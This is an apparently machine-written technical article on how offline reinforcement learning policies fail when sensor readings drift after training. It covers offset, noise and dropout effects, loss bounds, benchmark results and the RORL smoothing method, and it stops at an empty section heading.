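# Offline reinforcement learning when sensors change after training: how policies fail and how they can adapt at deployment

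## Offline policies, observation functions and the ways sensors change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the program instead learns from a fixed dataset of recorded experience and has no contact with the real system during training. This suits robots, vehicles and medical treatment, where experiments are slow, costly or dangerous and logs of past operation often already exist. However, the program learns to act on sensor readings as they were at the time of recording, and sensors can later lose calibration, fail, slip on their mounts or start to report late. The program then bases its actions on readings that misrepresent the system, even though the system itself works as before.

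### A robot in a maze

In a simple example, a robot has to cross a maze to a marked goal. Its *state*, s, is everything about its situation that matters for what happens next, which here means its position and velocity. Its *action*, a, is a push in some direction. This is close to Maze2D, a standard test task in which the state is four numbers (two coordinates and two velocities) and the action is two (acceleration along each axis), according to *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024). After every action the robot receives a number called the *reward*, r. In this example, the reward is 1 when the robot reaches the goal, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that turns a state into an action, and the *dynamics* are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. This setup is called a Markov decision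 process, where "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next, without the history.

The *return* of a run is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of its rewards, where the *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a route that reaches the goal on the third action has a return of 0.9² = 0.81, and one that takes six actions has a return of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The *action-value function*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. At a junction where both routes begin, Q is 0.81 for the turn into the short corridor and 0.59 for the turn into the long one, so a policy that picks the action with the highest Q takes the short corridor.

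The learner estimates these values, usually with a neural network, by moving each Q(s, a) towards the target r + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would choose there. Each estimate therefore depends on the estimate for the next state and action.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In the offline setting the learner has only a list of transitions (s, a, r, s′). The controller that produced them, whether a person, a hand-written program or an older policy, is called the *behaviour policy*. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) treat it as unknown in *D4RL*. The simplest way to use such data is imitation, or *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to repeat the recorded action in each recorded state. But imitation often cannot beat the behaviour policy, as *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, which is a problem if the logs come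 from a mediocre driver. Offline reinforcement learning tries to do better than the behaviour policy. If some recorded runs go from A to B and others from B to C, it can combine them into a route from A to C that no recorded run took. Fu and colleagues call this *stitching*.

The problem is the action a′ in the target. Suppose the recorded robot always turned left or right at the junction and never drove straight on into the wall. The network still outputs a value for "straight on", say 0.95. This value is pure extrapolation, but it is higher than 0.81, so the policy picks that action. The error then spreads backwards, so the state one step before the junction gets a target of 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86, when the true figure is about 0.73. A robot learning online would try the move, hit the wall and correct the estimate, but an offline learner never gets that correction. Its values can be "arbitrarily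 erroneous" at actions far from the data, in the words of *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

Offline methods therefore commonly keep the policy close to the actions in the data, though they do so in different ways. TD3+BC adds an imitation term to an ordinary reinforcement learning objective. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) fits its values using only recorded actions, so it never has to evaluate an unseen one. Diffusion Q-learning (DQL) imitates the data with a more expressive network and uses Q-values to favour better actions. Other methods train many Q-networks and use the lowest estimate, because the networks are expected to disagree most where data are sparse.

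All of this restraint limits which actions the policy chooses in a given state, on the assumption that the policy's input is the true state. If the robot's position reading shifts by two cells, the policy will choose an action with excellent support in the data for the reported position, but the robot is somewhere else.

### The observation function

Control engineers have long written a system as two equations. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses a function f for how the state evolves and a separate function h for how sensors produce measurements from the state. The function h is the *observation function*, which maps the true state s to the reading o = h(s). With noisy sensors, h gives a probability for each possible reading instead of a single reading.

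In most offline training sets, the recorded reading is the state itself, so the observation function is h(s) = s and the problem is *fully observed*. Suppose the position sensor develops a constant error b after training, so that h(s) = s + b. A robot that reads "column 5" may be in column 3 with an error of +2 or in column 7 with an error of −2, and it cannot tell which from the reading alone. The problem is now *partially observed*, even though the sensor still responds perfectly to every movement. If the policy had access to b, it could subtract it from the reading, and the problem would be fully observed again.

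In a partially observed problem, the best action can depend on past readings and actions as well as the latest reading. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists two usual remedies, which are to give the policy several past readings at once or to use a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. A policy trained on clean, fully observed data normally has neither, because it didn't need them in training. Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, using a method called FORL. To their knowledge, it is the first work to deploy offline policies where the observation function keeps changing over time.

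### Drift in the readings and other kinds of change

*Observation drift* is a change in the observation function after training, while the dynamics and rewards stay the same. Several related problems cause similar failures but need different solutions.

Waxing the maze floor changes the dynamics, because the same push now carries the robot further, while moving the goal changes the reward. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses deployment changes of these kinds and observes that actions that were optimal under the dataset may stop being optimal. Observation drift, by contrast, doesn't change the best action in each true state. A policy that learned those actions still contains them, but it selects the action for the wrong state. Correcting the input can therefore help with drift, but not with a moved goal.

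Observation drift differs from corrupted training data, where the log contains errors and the learner has to avoid learning from them. With drift, the log is clean and the problem starts at deployment. Even when nothing changes, a policy may reach parts of the maze that the log hardly covers, where its readings are correct but unlike most of the training data.

Changes in dynamics and changes in sensors are easy to separate in theory but hard to separate on a robot, partly because they occur together and partly because they can produce similar readings. Suppose the robot pushes forward and its speed reading is a fifth lower than expected. The floor may have more friction, in which case the robot should push harder, or the speed sensor may now read 20 per cent low, in which case pushing harder is a mistake. The literature does not always distinguish the two either. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation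 For Robot Policies* (Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2026) tests walking robots under slippery ground, rough terrain and added weights, which are all changes in dynamics, but formally describes every shift as a change in the stream of observations. Such results are evidence about deployment change in general and only indirectly about sensors.

### Kinds of observation drift

The table sets out the main ways in which readings can change, with s standing for the true state.

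| Kind of drift | What the policy receives | Physical example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | s + b | A robot joint whose zero point is a degree out until the next recalibration |
| Scaling | c × s | A wheel-speed sensor that reads high because the tyre has worn down |
| Random noise | s + ε, with a fresh ε at every step | Electrical interference on a range finder |
| Adversarial perturbation | s + δ, with a small δ picked to do the most damage | An attacker who feeds a satellite-navigation receiver a slightly false signal |
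| Missing sensor | s with some entries frozen or set to a default | A loose cable |
| Delay or changed sampling rate | The state from n steps ago, or a new reading only every k steps | An overloaded computer that passes on measurements late |
| Changed camera view or appearance | A different image of the same scene | A knocked camera bracket, or evening light in place of daylight |
| Reordered channels | The entries of s in another order | Two connectors swapped during a repair |

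These changes differ in how much information they preserve. An offset, a non-zero scaling or a reordering preserves all of it, so anyone who knew the change could undo it from a single reading. Noise and missing sensors destroy information, so knowing that a cable is loose, for example, does not recover the measurement. Delay falls in between, because the current position can be estimated fairly well from an old position and the actions taken since. Delay also fits the definition awkwardly, because the reading depends on a past state rather than the current one. The usual fix is to redefine the state to include the last few states.

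Dulac-Arnold and colleagues simulate hardware failures in which a sensor gets stuck at a value or drops out and sends a default. They vary both the chance of a failure and the number of steps it lasts. Changes in appearance can affect more than the policy's input. In *EvoHIL* (2026), where robots keep learning with human help, a fixed visual model is used to determine success from camera images, so a change in appearance also corrupts the reward signal.

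Moving a sensor is a separate kind of change, and it matters in fluid control, where a few probes sample a large flow. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (Akhare, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy offline for many sensor layouts by giving the network the sensor positions as an extra input. The order of the sensors does not affect the network's output. The method requires someone to supply the sensors' current positions, which nobody knows for most of the drift in the table.

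The timing of a sensor change matters as well as its form. In drift *between episodes*, the change stays fixed during each episode (one run from start to finish) but differs from one episode to the next, as when a robot gets a new calibration error every morning. In drift *within an episode*, the change happens while the policy is acting. Ada and colleagues keep one offset per episode in their main experiments and change it every 50 steps in a further set. Under a constant offset b, the difference between two successive readings equals the robot's true movement, because b cancels. When the offset jumps mid-episode, the difference at that step also includes the jump, so a method that relies on movements has to handle an incorrect one.

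### Benchmarks and scores

Most offline methods are evaluated on D4RL, a collection of datasets. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, still call it the default benchmark, though its simulation software is no longer maintained and they have had to regenerate the data on current versions. Each task pairs a dataset, typically of about a million steps, with a simulator for testing the finished policy. Maze2D has a point-like robot and three mazes of growing size, "umaze", "medium" and "large"; the data come from a planner that visits randomly selected goals. AntMaze puts a four-legged robot with eight joints into the same mazes and gives a reward only at the goal. In its "diverse" datasets, the robot starts from random places and heads for random goals. In the kitchen tasks, a robot arm does things such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle. Fu and colleagues chose simulators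 as a compromise, because tests on real systems are hard to standardise and share. The simulator gives the same kind of readings at test time as in the data, so anyone who wants observation drift has to add it. Ada and colleagues add offsets taken from recorded time series, such as Australian electricity demand.

Raw returns are not comparable across tasks, so D4RL converts them to a *normalised score*: 100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score). A policy that pushes in random directions gets 0 and a reference expert gets 100. If random pushing earned 20 on some task and the expert earned 220, a policy that earned 120 would have a normalised score of 50. The reference expert varies by task. For Maze2D, it is the hand-designed controller that collected the data. For AntMaze, it is the best possible score, so the normalised score is the percentage of runs that reach the goal.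 Scores can fall below 0 or above 100. The recorded runs in the Maze2D "umaze" dataset average −12.55 by the figures in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, presumably because a robot on its way to other goals spends little time near the goal used for scoring. Younis and colleagues report 133.4 for IQL on expert data from a hammering task. A score of 100 can also represent different returns in different collections. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot outside D4RL's maze tasks, the expert that Younis and colleagues use earns 1.34 times the return of D4RL's expert.

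OGBench (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a newer and harder collection, with 85 datasets across 8 types of environment. Its tasks cover moving through mazes, handling objects and drawing. It is designed for policies that take a goal as an extra input and can aim for any state. Each task has five test goals, and a policy's score is its average success rate across them. For ordinary offline methods, which pursue one fixed reward, OGBench also has "singletask" versions that fix one of the five goals and label the recorded transitions with rewards for it (*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, 2026).

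### Diffusion models

Several of the methods against drift use *diffusion models*, the type of generative network best known from image generators. Training blends a real data point x with random noise ε to give √c·x + √(1 − c)·ε, where c ranges from nearly 1 (almost all data) to nearly 0 (almost all noise). The network takes the blend as input and learns to predict the noise in it. To generate a new sample, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time. A *conditional* diffusion model also takes an input that guides the result, such as the robot's recent movements. Diffusion models are useful here because they can represent several distinct possibilities. If the evidence fits four corners of the maze equally well, repeated samples can return each of the four corners, whereas a network that minimises its average error will predict a point somewhere in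 the middle, possibly inside a wall.

### Three ways to respond

*Test-time adaptation* is any adjustment made during deployment using data encountered there. Alfarra and colleagues define it for robots as a rule that updates the model's parameters, the received observation, or both, using only what is available during operation, without access to rewards or correct answers. A broader definition also includes methods that change only how the system selects its action. In ordinary further training, by contrast, the robot receives rewards that show how well it is doing.

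Designers can prepare a policy for drift beforehand by training it on many artificial disturbances or by making it insensitive to small errors in its input. The policy then needs no adaptation, so nothing extra has to run on the robot. The weakness, as Alfarra and colleagues argue about randomised training in simulation, is that designers have to list the relevant variations in advance and model them well enough.

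Another approach, used by FORL, is to *correct the observation*. The base policy from offline training stays unchanged, and a separate component estimates the true state and gives it to the policy in place of the raw reading. The approach depends on an accurate estimate, because the policy will act on a confident but wrong estimate just as it would on a faulty reading.

The remaining option is to *change the policy* while it operates, by updating its weights or by choosing differently among the actions it proposes. Alfarra and colleagues update the weights of policies for walking robots, using the Q estimates from training in place of the missing reward. Those estimates take the same sensor readings as the policy, so any sensor fault affects both.

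## Why a small sensor error can cost most of the return

A policy chooses its action from the sensor reading, but the action's effect and the reward both depend on the true state. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), which deals with policies trained online, writes the return under disturbed sensors as the expected discounted sum of r(sₜ, ãₜ), where sₜ is the true state and ãₜ is the action the policy picks from the disturbed reading. A sensor error therefore affects the return only through the actions it changes. A changed action can be harmless in an open room but lose most of the return at a junction.

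### From one false reading to a lost robot

Suppose the maze robot is in column 3 and its sensor reads "column 5". In the log, robots in column 5 went north because the wall has an opening there. The policy therefore pushes north, but in column 3 the wall is solid. The robot doesn't move, so the reading doesn't change. A policy without memory that always picks the same action for the same input will push against the wall until the episode ends.

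If column 3 also has an opening, the robot drives through it into a corridor off its route. The error then compounds, because every later turn is right for a position two columns east of the robot. If the route has five junctions, and at each there is an even chance that the robot's actual position and the one two columns east call for the same turn, only one run in 32 stays on the route to the end.

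The robot can also get position readings unlike any in the log, which forces the network to extrapolate. Near the eastern edge of the maze, the reported position is outside the maze, and elsewhere it can be inside a wall. Offline methods "struggle in cases not encountered in the training set", according to *Diffusion Policies for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Ada and colleagues note that disturbed readings make this weakness worse.

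These steps can happen in a different order. A large offset can put the first reading outside the training data, while a small one may never put any reading there. The small offset is harder to notice because it can produce an ordinary reading such as "column 5", whereas a position inside a wall is evidence of a fault.

### Why caution about unfamiliar actions gives no protection

Offline training already includes pessimism about unfamiliar actions, but this doesn't protect the policy from a sensor offset. Whether an action a counts as unfamiliar depends on how common it is in the recorded state s. At deployment, the policy has only the reading o, so it applies the comparison it learned in training to the pair (o, a), while the outcome depends on (o − b, a), where b is the offset. Because b was zero throughout training, the training objective doesn't depend on it.

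In the maze, the log contains many pushes north in column 5, so (column 5, north) is a well-supported pair with an accurate value. But the robot is actually in column 3 when it pushes north. This may be the kind of action that pessimism is meant to prevent, and the policy would have avoided it if its input had been "column 3".

Checking for unfamiliar inputs during operation would not solve this either. If a method trains many Q-networks, an engineer could use disagreement among their estimates as an alarm. But the networks take the false reading as input, and their estimates for column 5 agree because the data there are plentiful. The alarm could work once the readings fall outside the training data, but by then the robot may already be in the wrong corridor. Pessimism about actions also helps little at that point, because the log has no actions for a position inside a wall.

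### A constant offset and random noise of the same size

The return lost to a sensor error depends on the error's form as well as its size, as a one-dimensional example shows. An agent is at position s on a line, and its goal is at 0. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends within 0.5 of the goal. An action a moves it to s′ = s + a. Its policy is a = −0.5·o, where o is the position its sensor reads, so it pushes back by half of that reading. With a correct sensor, its distance from the goal halves at every step, and it eventually earns the reward on every step.

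If the sensor has a constant offset of 1, then o = s + 1 and the next position is s′ = s − 0.5(s + 1) = 0.5s − 0.5. Adding 1 to both sides gives s′ + 1 = 0.5(s + 1), so each step now halves the agent's distance to −1. An agent that starts at 3 moves as follows.

| Step | True position | Reading | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
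| 4 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.125 |

The agent reaches the goal at step 2 and then leaves it, because the reading there is 1. It earns two rewards as it passes through and none afterwards. At −1 the reading is 0 and the push is 0, so the agent stays there permanently. If it had started at −3, it would have approached −1 from the other side and never earned anything. If the training data came from a controller that reaches the goal and stays, a reading of 0 with a push of 0 would be the most common pair in the log, so the agent's inputs and actions would look normal despite the failure.

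Random noise of the same typical size does much less damage than the offset. Let o = s + ε, where ε is drawn afresh at every step from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that the root-mean-square error of the reading is 1 in both cases. The next position is now s′ = 0.5s − 0.5ε. In the long run the position is Gaussian with mean 0, and its variance v satisfies v = 0.25v + 0.25, which gives v = 1/3 and a standard deviation of about 0.58. The position is therefore within 0.5 of zero, and the agent earns the reward, on about 61% of steps. The noise pushes the agent off course in a random direction at each step, and later readings correct for the displacement, whereas the offset always pushes it in the same direction.

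The next table gives the long-run share of steps with a reward as the error grows.

| Size of error | Constant offset of this size | Noise with this standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 85% |
| 1 | 0% | 61% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% |

Noise degrades performance gradually, but the effect of an offset is abrupt. In the long run, an offset of up to 0.5 has no effect on the reward, and a larger one removes all of it. A small increase in calibration error can therefore reduce an agent's reward from full to none if it moves the agent outside the rewarded region.

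A policy that pushes back by a tenth of the reading instead of half reduces the damage from noise but not from the offset. Noise with standard deviation 1 then leaves a spread of only 0.23, and the agent earns the reward on 97% of steps. Under the offset, the agent still settles at −1, only more slowly.

The example leaves out walls, junctions and unfamiliar inputs. Noise can also do more harm than a constant offset. If a robot is driving along the edge of a drop, one noisy reading could end the run, while an offset that keeps it further from the edge would do no harm.

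### A bound on the loss

*When Sensors Fail* (Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis et al., 2026) proves an upper bound on how much return a policy can lose when sensors drop out. In the paper's model, individual sensors switch at random between working and failed, and so do groups of sensors, such as those that share a power line. The policy receives a sensor's signal only if both the sensor and its group are working, and receives a zero otherwise.

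The loss at each step can be measured as the difference between the Q-values of two actions in the same true state, one chosen from the full readings and one chosen from the readings with some values set to zero. This difference includes later consequences because Q is a long-run value, but it assumes correct readings from the next step onwards. The total loss is the sum of the absolute differences, discounted by γ.

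The bound uses two measures of smoothness. The first, L_π, limits how much the policy's action can change when the sensor reading changes by one unit. If the policy samples actions from a distribution, this change is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the action distributions before and after the reading changes, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. The second, L_Q, limits how much the long-run value can change when the action changes by one unit.

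The argument takes a few lines. When sensor i fails, its reading changes from its true value to zero, so the size of the change is the size of the signal, |hᵢ|. The action then moves by at most L_π·|hᵢ|, and its value changes by at most L_Q·L_π·|hᵢ|. Sensor i fails for a fraction dᵢ of the time and has an average signal size of mᵢ, so it contributes at most L_Q·L_π·dᵢ·mᵢ per step on average. Adding up the sensors and the discounted steps gives

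mean loss ≤ L_Q·L_π / (1 − γ) × (d₁m₁ + d₂m₂ + …).

Suppose L_Q = 2, L_π = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. The failure and recovery rates in the simulations in *When Sensors Fail* imply that each sensor is down about 39% of the time. With one such sensor and an average signal size of 0.8, the mean loss is at most 2 × 0.5 × 0.39 × 0.8 / 0.01 ≈ 31. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the maximum return is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so this bound is informative. With ten such sensors, the bound rises to about 310, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 100.

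The mean depends only on each sensor's own downtime, so a power fault that disables six sensors at once has the same limit as six separate faults with the same total downtime. The two cases could well differ in practice, because a robot may work without one joint sensor but not without all of them.

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also bound the loss in a single run, with probability at least 1 − δ. The amount above the mean is at most

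C × min{ √(2τ·ln(2/δ) / (1 − γ²)) + (4/3)·τ·ln(2/δ), 1/(1 − γ) }.

Here C is L_Q·L_π times the sum of the largest possible sensor signals. The mixing time τ is roughly the number of steps after which the robot's state and the pattern of failures no longer depend much on how they started. Long outages make τ larger. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the second term in the braces becomes the smaller one once τ reaches 9 steps. The theorem's bound on the loss is then the mean plus C/(1 − γ). This is weaker than the bound of C/(1 − γ) that holds with certainty, so this part of the theorem adds nothing for persistent faults.

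The theorem assumes that the sensor signals are bounded and that L_π and L_Q are finite. It also assumes that the state and the failures together settle into a stable long-run distribution, in which the failures are independent of the state. This independence is doubtful for long outages. A robot that acts with readings missing ends up in different places than it otherwise would, so its position eventually depends on which sensors have failed. A finite L_Q is also a demanding assumption in a maze, where a slightly different push can send the robot into another corridor and change the long-run value by a large amount. The bound still holds in that case, but L_Q is so large that the bound is too loose to be informative.

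### The same argument for a constant offset

*When Sensors Fail* does not cover offsets. The extension in the next few paragraphs is the present author's own.

If every reading is off by a constant b, the action moves by at most L_π·|b| and its value changes by at most L_Q·L_π·|b|. This is true at every step and in every state, so averages and mixing times are unnecessary. Summing the discounted steps gives

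loss ≤ L_Q·L_π·|b| / (1 − γ).

When several sensors have offsets, |b| is the sum of their absolute sizes. The limit applies to the actual expected return because of a standard result, the performance difference lemma. By this lemma, the gap in return between two policies equals the discounted sum of these value differences over the states that the second policy visits. With L_Q = 2, L_π = 0.5, |b| = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.01 = 30, which is 30% of the largest possible return if rewards lie between 0 and 1. This is nearly the same limit as for the sensor that was down 39% of the time.

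The formula gives the same limit for noise and for an offset with the same average absolute error. Comparing this limit with actual losses for the agent on the line requires a smoother reward, because a reward that jumps at 0.5 has no finite L_Q. Suppose the agent instead receives a penalty at every step equal to its distance from the goal. An error of one unit in its push then reduces the return by 0.99 at the next step and by 0.495 times the previous amount at each step after that, so L_Q = 0.99 / (1 − 0.495) ≈ 1.96. L_π is 0.5. For an offset of 1, the limit is 1.96 × 0.5 × 1 / 0.01 ≈ 98, and an agent that starts at the goal loses 98. Noise with an average absolute size of 1 has the same limit, but the actual loss is about 57.

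So the limit is exact for the offset in this example and far too high for the noise. It also shows why a gentler policy barely reduces the loss from an offset. When the agent pushes back by a tenth of the reading, L_π falls from 0.5 to 0.1. But a displaced agent then takes longer to return, so L_Q rises from 1.96 to about 9.1, and the limit falls only from 98 to 91. The actual loss from the offset also falls to 91, while the loss from noise falls from 57 to about 22. An engineer who measures only L_π could conclude that the gentler policy is five times as robust, even though it reduces the loss from an offset by only about 7%.

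### How far offline policies fall in experiments

Ada and colleagues measure the loss by adding offsets to the position readings in five maze tasks and scaling the offsets by 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At 0 the readings are correct, as in training, and at 1 they carry the full offset. For each combination they use offsets from five recorded time series and average over five random seeds. The score of the uncorrected policy, trained with DQL, already shows what they call a "sudden drop" at 0.25.

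The full offsets are comparable in size to the maze, because Ada and colleagues take them from time series rescaled to the range of positions in the dataset. In one task, the readings were 5.51 units from the true position on average, and never less than 2.26. At a scale of 0.25, the average error in that task would be about 1.4 units. The early drop is therefore better evidence about modest errors than the scores at full offset.

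The edge in the one-dimensional example suggests an early, steep drop in return. A robot in a maze can tolerate an error that is small relative to the width of a corridor, but a larger one can put its reported position on the other side of a wall. The bound can still hold for these tasks, but because it grows in proportion to the offset, it doesn't show where the drop will occur.

The table gives uncorrected scores at full offset, averaged over the five time series. Dashes mark combinations that Ada and colleagues do not report. Of the four methods, only RORL trains its policy to act similarly when readings differ slightly.

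| Task | DQL | Range of DQL across the series | IQL | TD3+BC | RORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D medium | 10.0 | −2.3 to 30.2 | 9.6 | 8.3 | 50.0 |
| Maze2D large | 3.5 | −2.1 to 16.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| AntMaze umaze | 16.1 | 5.8 to 24.2 | 15.9 | – | – |
| AntMaze medium | 18.9 | 10.0 to 31.0 | 8.0 | – | – |
| AntMaze large | 6.0 | 2.5 to 11.0 | – | – | – |

The negative scores are worse than random pushing would get. Random pushing at least moves the robot around, whereas a policy with a false position can stay pressed against the same wall. Ada and colleagues show the clean scores only as plots, so an exact percentage loss is unavailable. But the policies can clearly score much higher. With one of the time series, a DQL policy with the same weights scores 4.7 in the medium maze on raw readings and 103.4 when FORL supplies a state estimate.

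DQL, IQL and TD3+BC constrain their actions in different ways, but they score within two points of one another in the two Maze2D tasks. This fits the argument that constraining actions does not protect against false inputs. RORL has no advantage in the large maze but does much better in the medium maze, so training for smoothness can help against an offset, contrary to what the one-dimensional example would suggest.

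Robot arms also do badly. In an OGBench task where an arm has to move a cube, Ada and colleagues add offsets, at only a quarter of the full scale, to 17 readings, including joint angles, joint speeds and the position of the gripper. The uncorrected policy, trained with another offline method called Flow Q-learning, succeeds in 0.1% of runs on average. Modest errors can evidently make a policy fail when many sensors have them at once, which agrees with the bound's sum over sensors. In the D4RL kitchen task, with offsets on two joints, DQL scores 13.8. That score is harder to interpret because the tests also start the arm from a wide range of angles, and the unusual starts may cause some of the loss.

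The one-dimensional example suggests that offsets that change every 50 steps should do less harm than constant ones, because errors in different directions partly cancel and a stuck robot gets a new reading. In AntMaze umaze, uncorrected DQL does score higher with changing offsets, at 38.7 against 16.1 with constant ones. In the other three mazes tested, it scores slightly lower with changing offsets, for instance 8.7 against 10.0 in Maze2D medium. Fifty steps may be long enough for a robot to get lost in a larger maze, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

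### Whether online training would help

A policy trained online can fail in the same way, because it too learns to act on the readings it had in training. But an online learner can practise with faulty sensors and find out what its actions lead to. Yang and Xu (2024), in *DMBP*, argue that offline agents cannot do this, because they cannot train against an adversary that disturbs their readings while they act. A fixed log records only what happened after actions chosen from correct readings, so it can't be used to check where a robot would have gone if it had acted on false ones.

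Vogt-Lowell and colleagues train simulated walking and running robots online with sensor failures present, but every type of policy still earns less than it does with full readings. On average, the ordinary network without memory loses the most, and a Transformer, which can use past readings, loses the least. The outages in these tests are also short, whereas a calibration offset can last for the whole episode. At the stated recovery rate of 90% per step, a failed group of sensors is back after 1.1 steps on average, so a policy rarely has to act without the same readings for long.

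Much of the theory also assumes small errors. Most work on disturbed observations limits the error to a fixed radius ε around the true state, according to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*. In one test in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024), where the agents also learn online, an attacker can change the brightness of each pixel in the Atari game Freeway by up to 15 levels out of 255. Such a change can be very damaging but leaves the picture recognisable, whereas a sensor offset can shift the robot's reported position into a different corridor.

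## Preparing the policy before deployment

One way to handle sensor drift is to prepare the policy for it during training and keep the policy fixed at deployment. The robot then runs no extra computation, and no unsupervised update can make the policy worse. A prepared policy is also ready from the first step. A method that estimates an offset from recent data has to collect that data first, and a robot that starts at the top of a staircase may fall before it has enough.

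The best argument for preparing a policy before deployment is that engineers can test the same policy they release. They can run a fixed policy through thousands of simulated faults, but a policy that keeps adapting may behave differently a week later, depending on data that nobody had at release. This advantage is a little smaller in offline reinforcement learning, because people often use logged data when they have no good simulator. They can still perturb the readings in every recorded state and measure how much the chosen action changes, which requires only the log.

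### Smoothing the policy around the data

*RORL* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) trains an offline policy to act almost the same when its readings are slightly wrong. It starts with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a popular offline method that lowers the values of actions outside the data. On a simulated two-legged walker, CQL's Q-values changed sharply between neighbouring states, and the policy lost much of its score under even tiny errors if an adversary picked them.

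RORL first rescales every reading to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the dataset, so an error of 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation for a joint angle and a speed alike. It then surrounds each recorded state s with a box of perturbed states:

B(s, ε) = {ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading i}.

RORL's underlying learner has ten Q-networks and uses their lowest estimate in its targets. RORL adds three terms to the training objective, all of which use states from the box.

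One term smooths the values. For a recorded action a, let δ = Q(ŝ, a) − Q(s, a) be the change in value when the state moves from s to ŝ. The loss is (1 − τ)δ² if δ is positive and τδ² if δ is negative, taken at the ŝ in the box that makes it largest. With the default τ = 0.2, a rise of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.008 and a fall of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.002. Penalizing rises more makes sense offline, where overestimated values cause most of the harm.

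Another term smooths the policy by penalising the largest difference within the box between the action distributions π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ). The difference is the Jeffreys divergence, the average of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and means m apart, it equals m²/(2σ²). With σ = 0.1, a shift of 0.1 in the average push gives a divergence of 0.5, and a shift of 0.2 gives 2.

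Because smoothing gives neighbouring states similar values, it can spread a high value from the edge of the data to states absent from the log, such as the far side of a ledge. The remaining term counters this by sampling an action â from the current policy at a perturbed state ŝ and moving Q(ŝ, â) towards Q(ŝ, â) − λu, where u is the standard deviation of the ten networks' estimates and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This keeps pushing the value down for as long as the estimates differ, which is mainly where data are scarce.

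An exact search for the worst state in each box would be slow, so RORL draws 10 or 20 states at random and uses the worst of them. A gradient search produced very similar policies but took about two and a half times as long. Training with RORL's three terms takes about 30 seconds per thousand steps, compared with 13 for the same learner without them. The terms add no computation at deployment because the finished policy is an ordinary network.

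For their main tests, Yang and colleagues trained on medium-quality data from three simulated robots and then disturbed the readings by up to ε = 0.3. Random errors came from a uniform distribution over the box. Adversarial errors came from a search, with access to the policy, for the reading that either changed the action most or led to the action with the lowest Q-value. The table gives normalised scores averaged over error sizes from 0 to 0.3. SAC-10 is the ten-network learner without RORL's extra terms, and EDAC adds a term that makes the ten networks more diverse.

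| Robot | Method | Random errors | Largest change in action | Lowest value, with gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | RORL | 58.6 | 49.5 | 28.2 |
| | EDAC | 59.2 | 44.5 | 25.0 |
| | SAC-10 | 60.1 | 45.6 | 25.7 |
| Walker2d | RORL | 94.1 | 91.0 | 43.3 |
| | EDAC | 95.1 | 68.3 | 35.9 |
| | SAC-10 | 48.2 | 37.0 | 18.5 |
| Hopper | RORL | 84.8 | 78.4 | 34.7 |
| | EDAC | 72.2 | 69.7 | 23.7 |
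| | SAC-10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

RORL does best on all three robots against an adversary, though only by a few points on HalfCheetah. It does best only on Hopper when the errors are random. SAC-10 had not learned the Hopper task even with clean readings, so its Hopper scores are not evidence about its robustness.

The adversarial columns are probably the better guide to the effect of sensor offsets. An adversary that can pick any point in the box at every step could pick the same displacement each time, which would be a constant offset, whereas random errors redrawn at each step partly cancel.

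It is less clear that smoothing is responsible for the improvement. On Walker2d, removing the penalty on uncertain values lowered the average score over five kinds of error from 71.2 to 45.2, while removing policy smoothing lowered it only to 65.3 and removing value smoothing only to 68.7. Part of the larger drop reflects worse learning in general, because the penalty also raises the score with clean readings. Still, when Yang and colleagues added both smoothing terms but not the penalty to EDAC, the policy did slightly better under the largest errors and clearly worse overall. Adding smoothing to IQL produced only slight gains on two robots and almost none on HalfCheetah.

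For problems where rewards and dynamics are linear in known features, Yang and colleagues prove a tighter bound than an earlier method's on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. The bound assumes correct sensor readings at deployment, so it gives no guarantee under sensor error.

### Filling a gap from past readings

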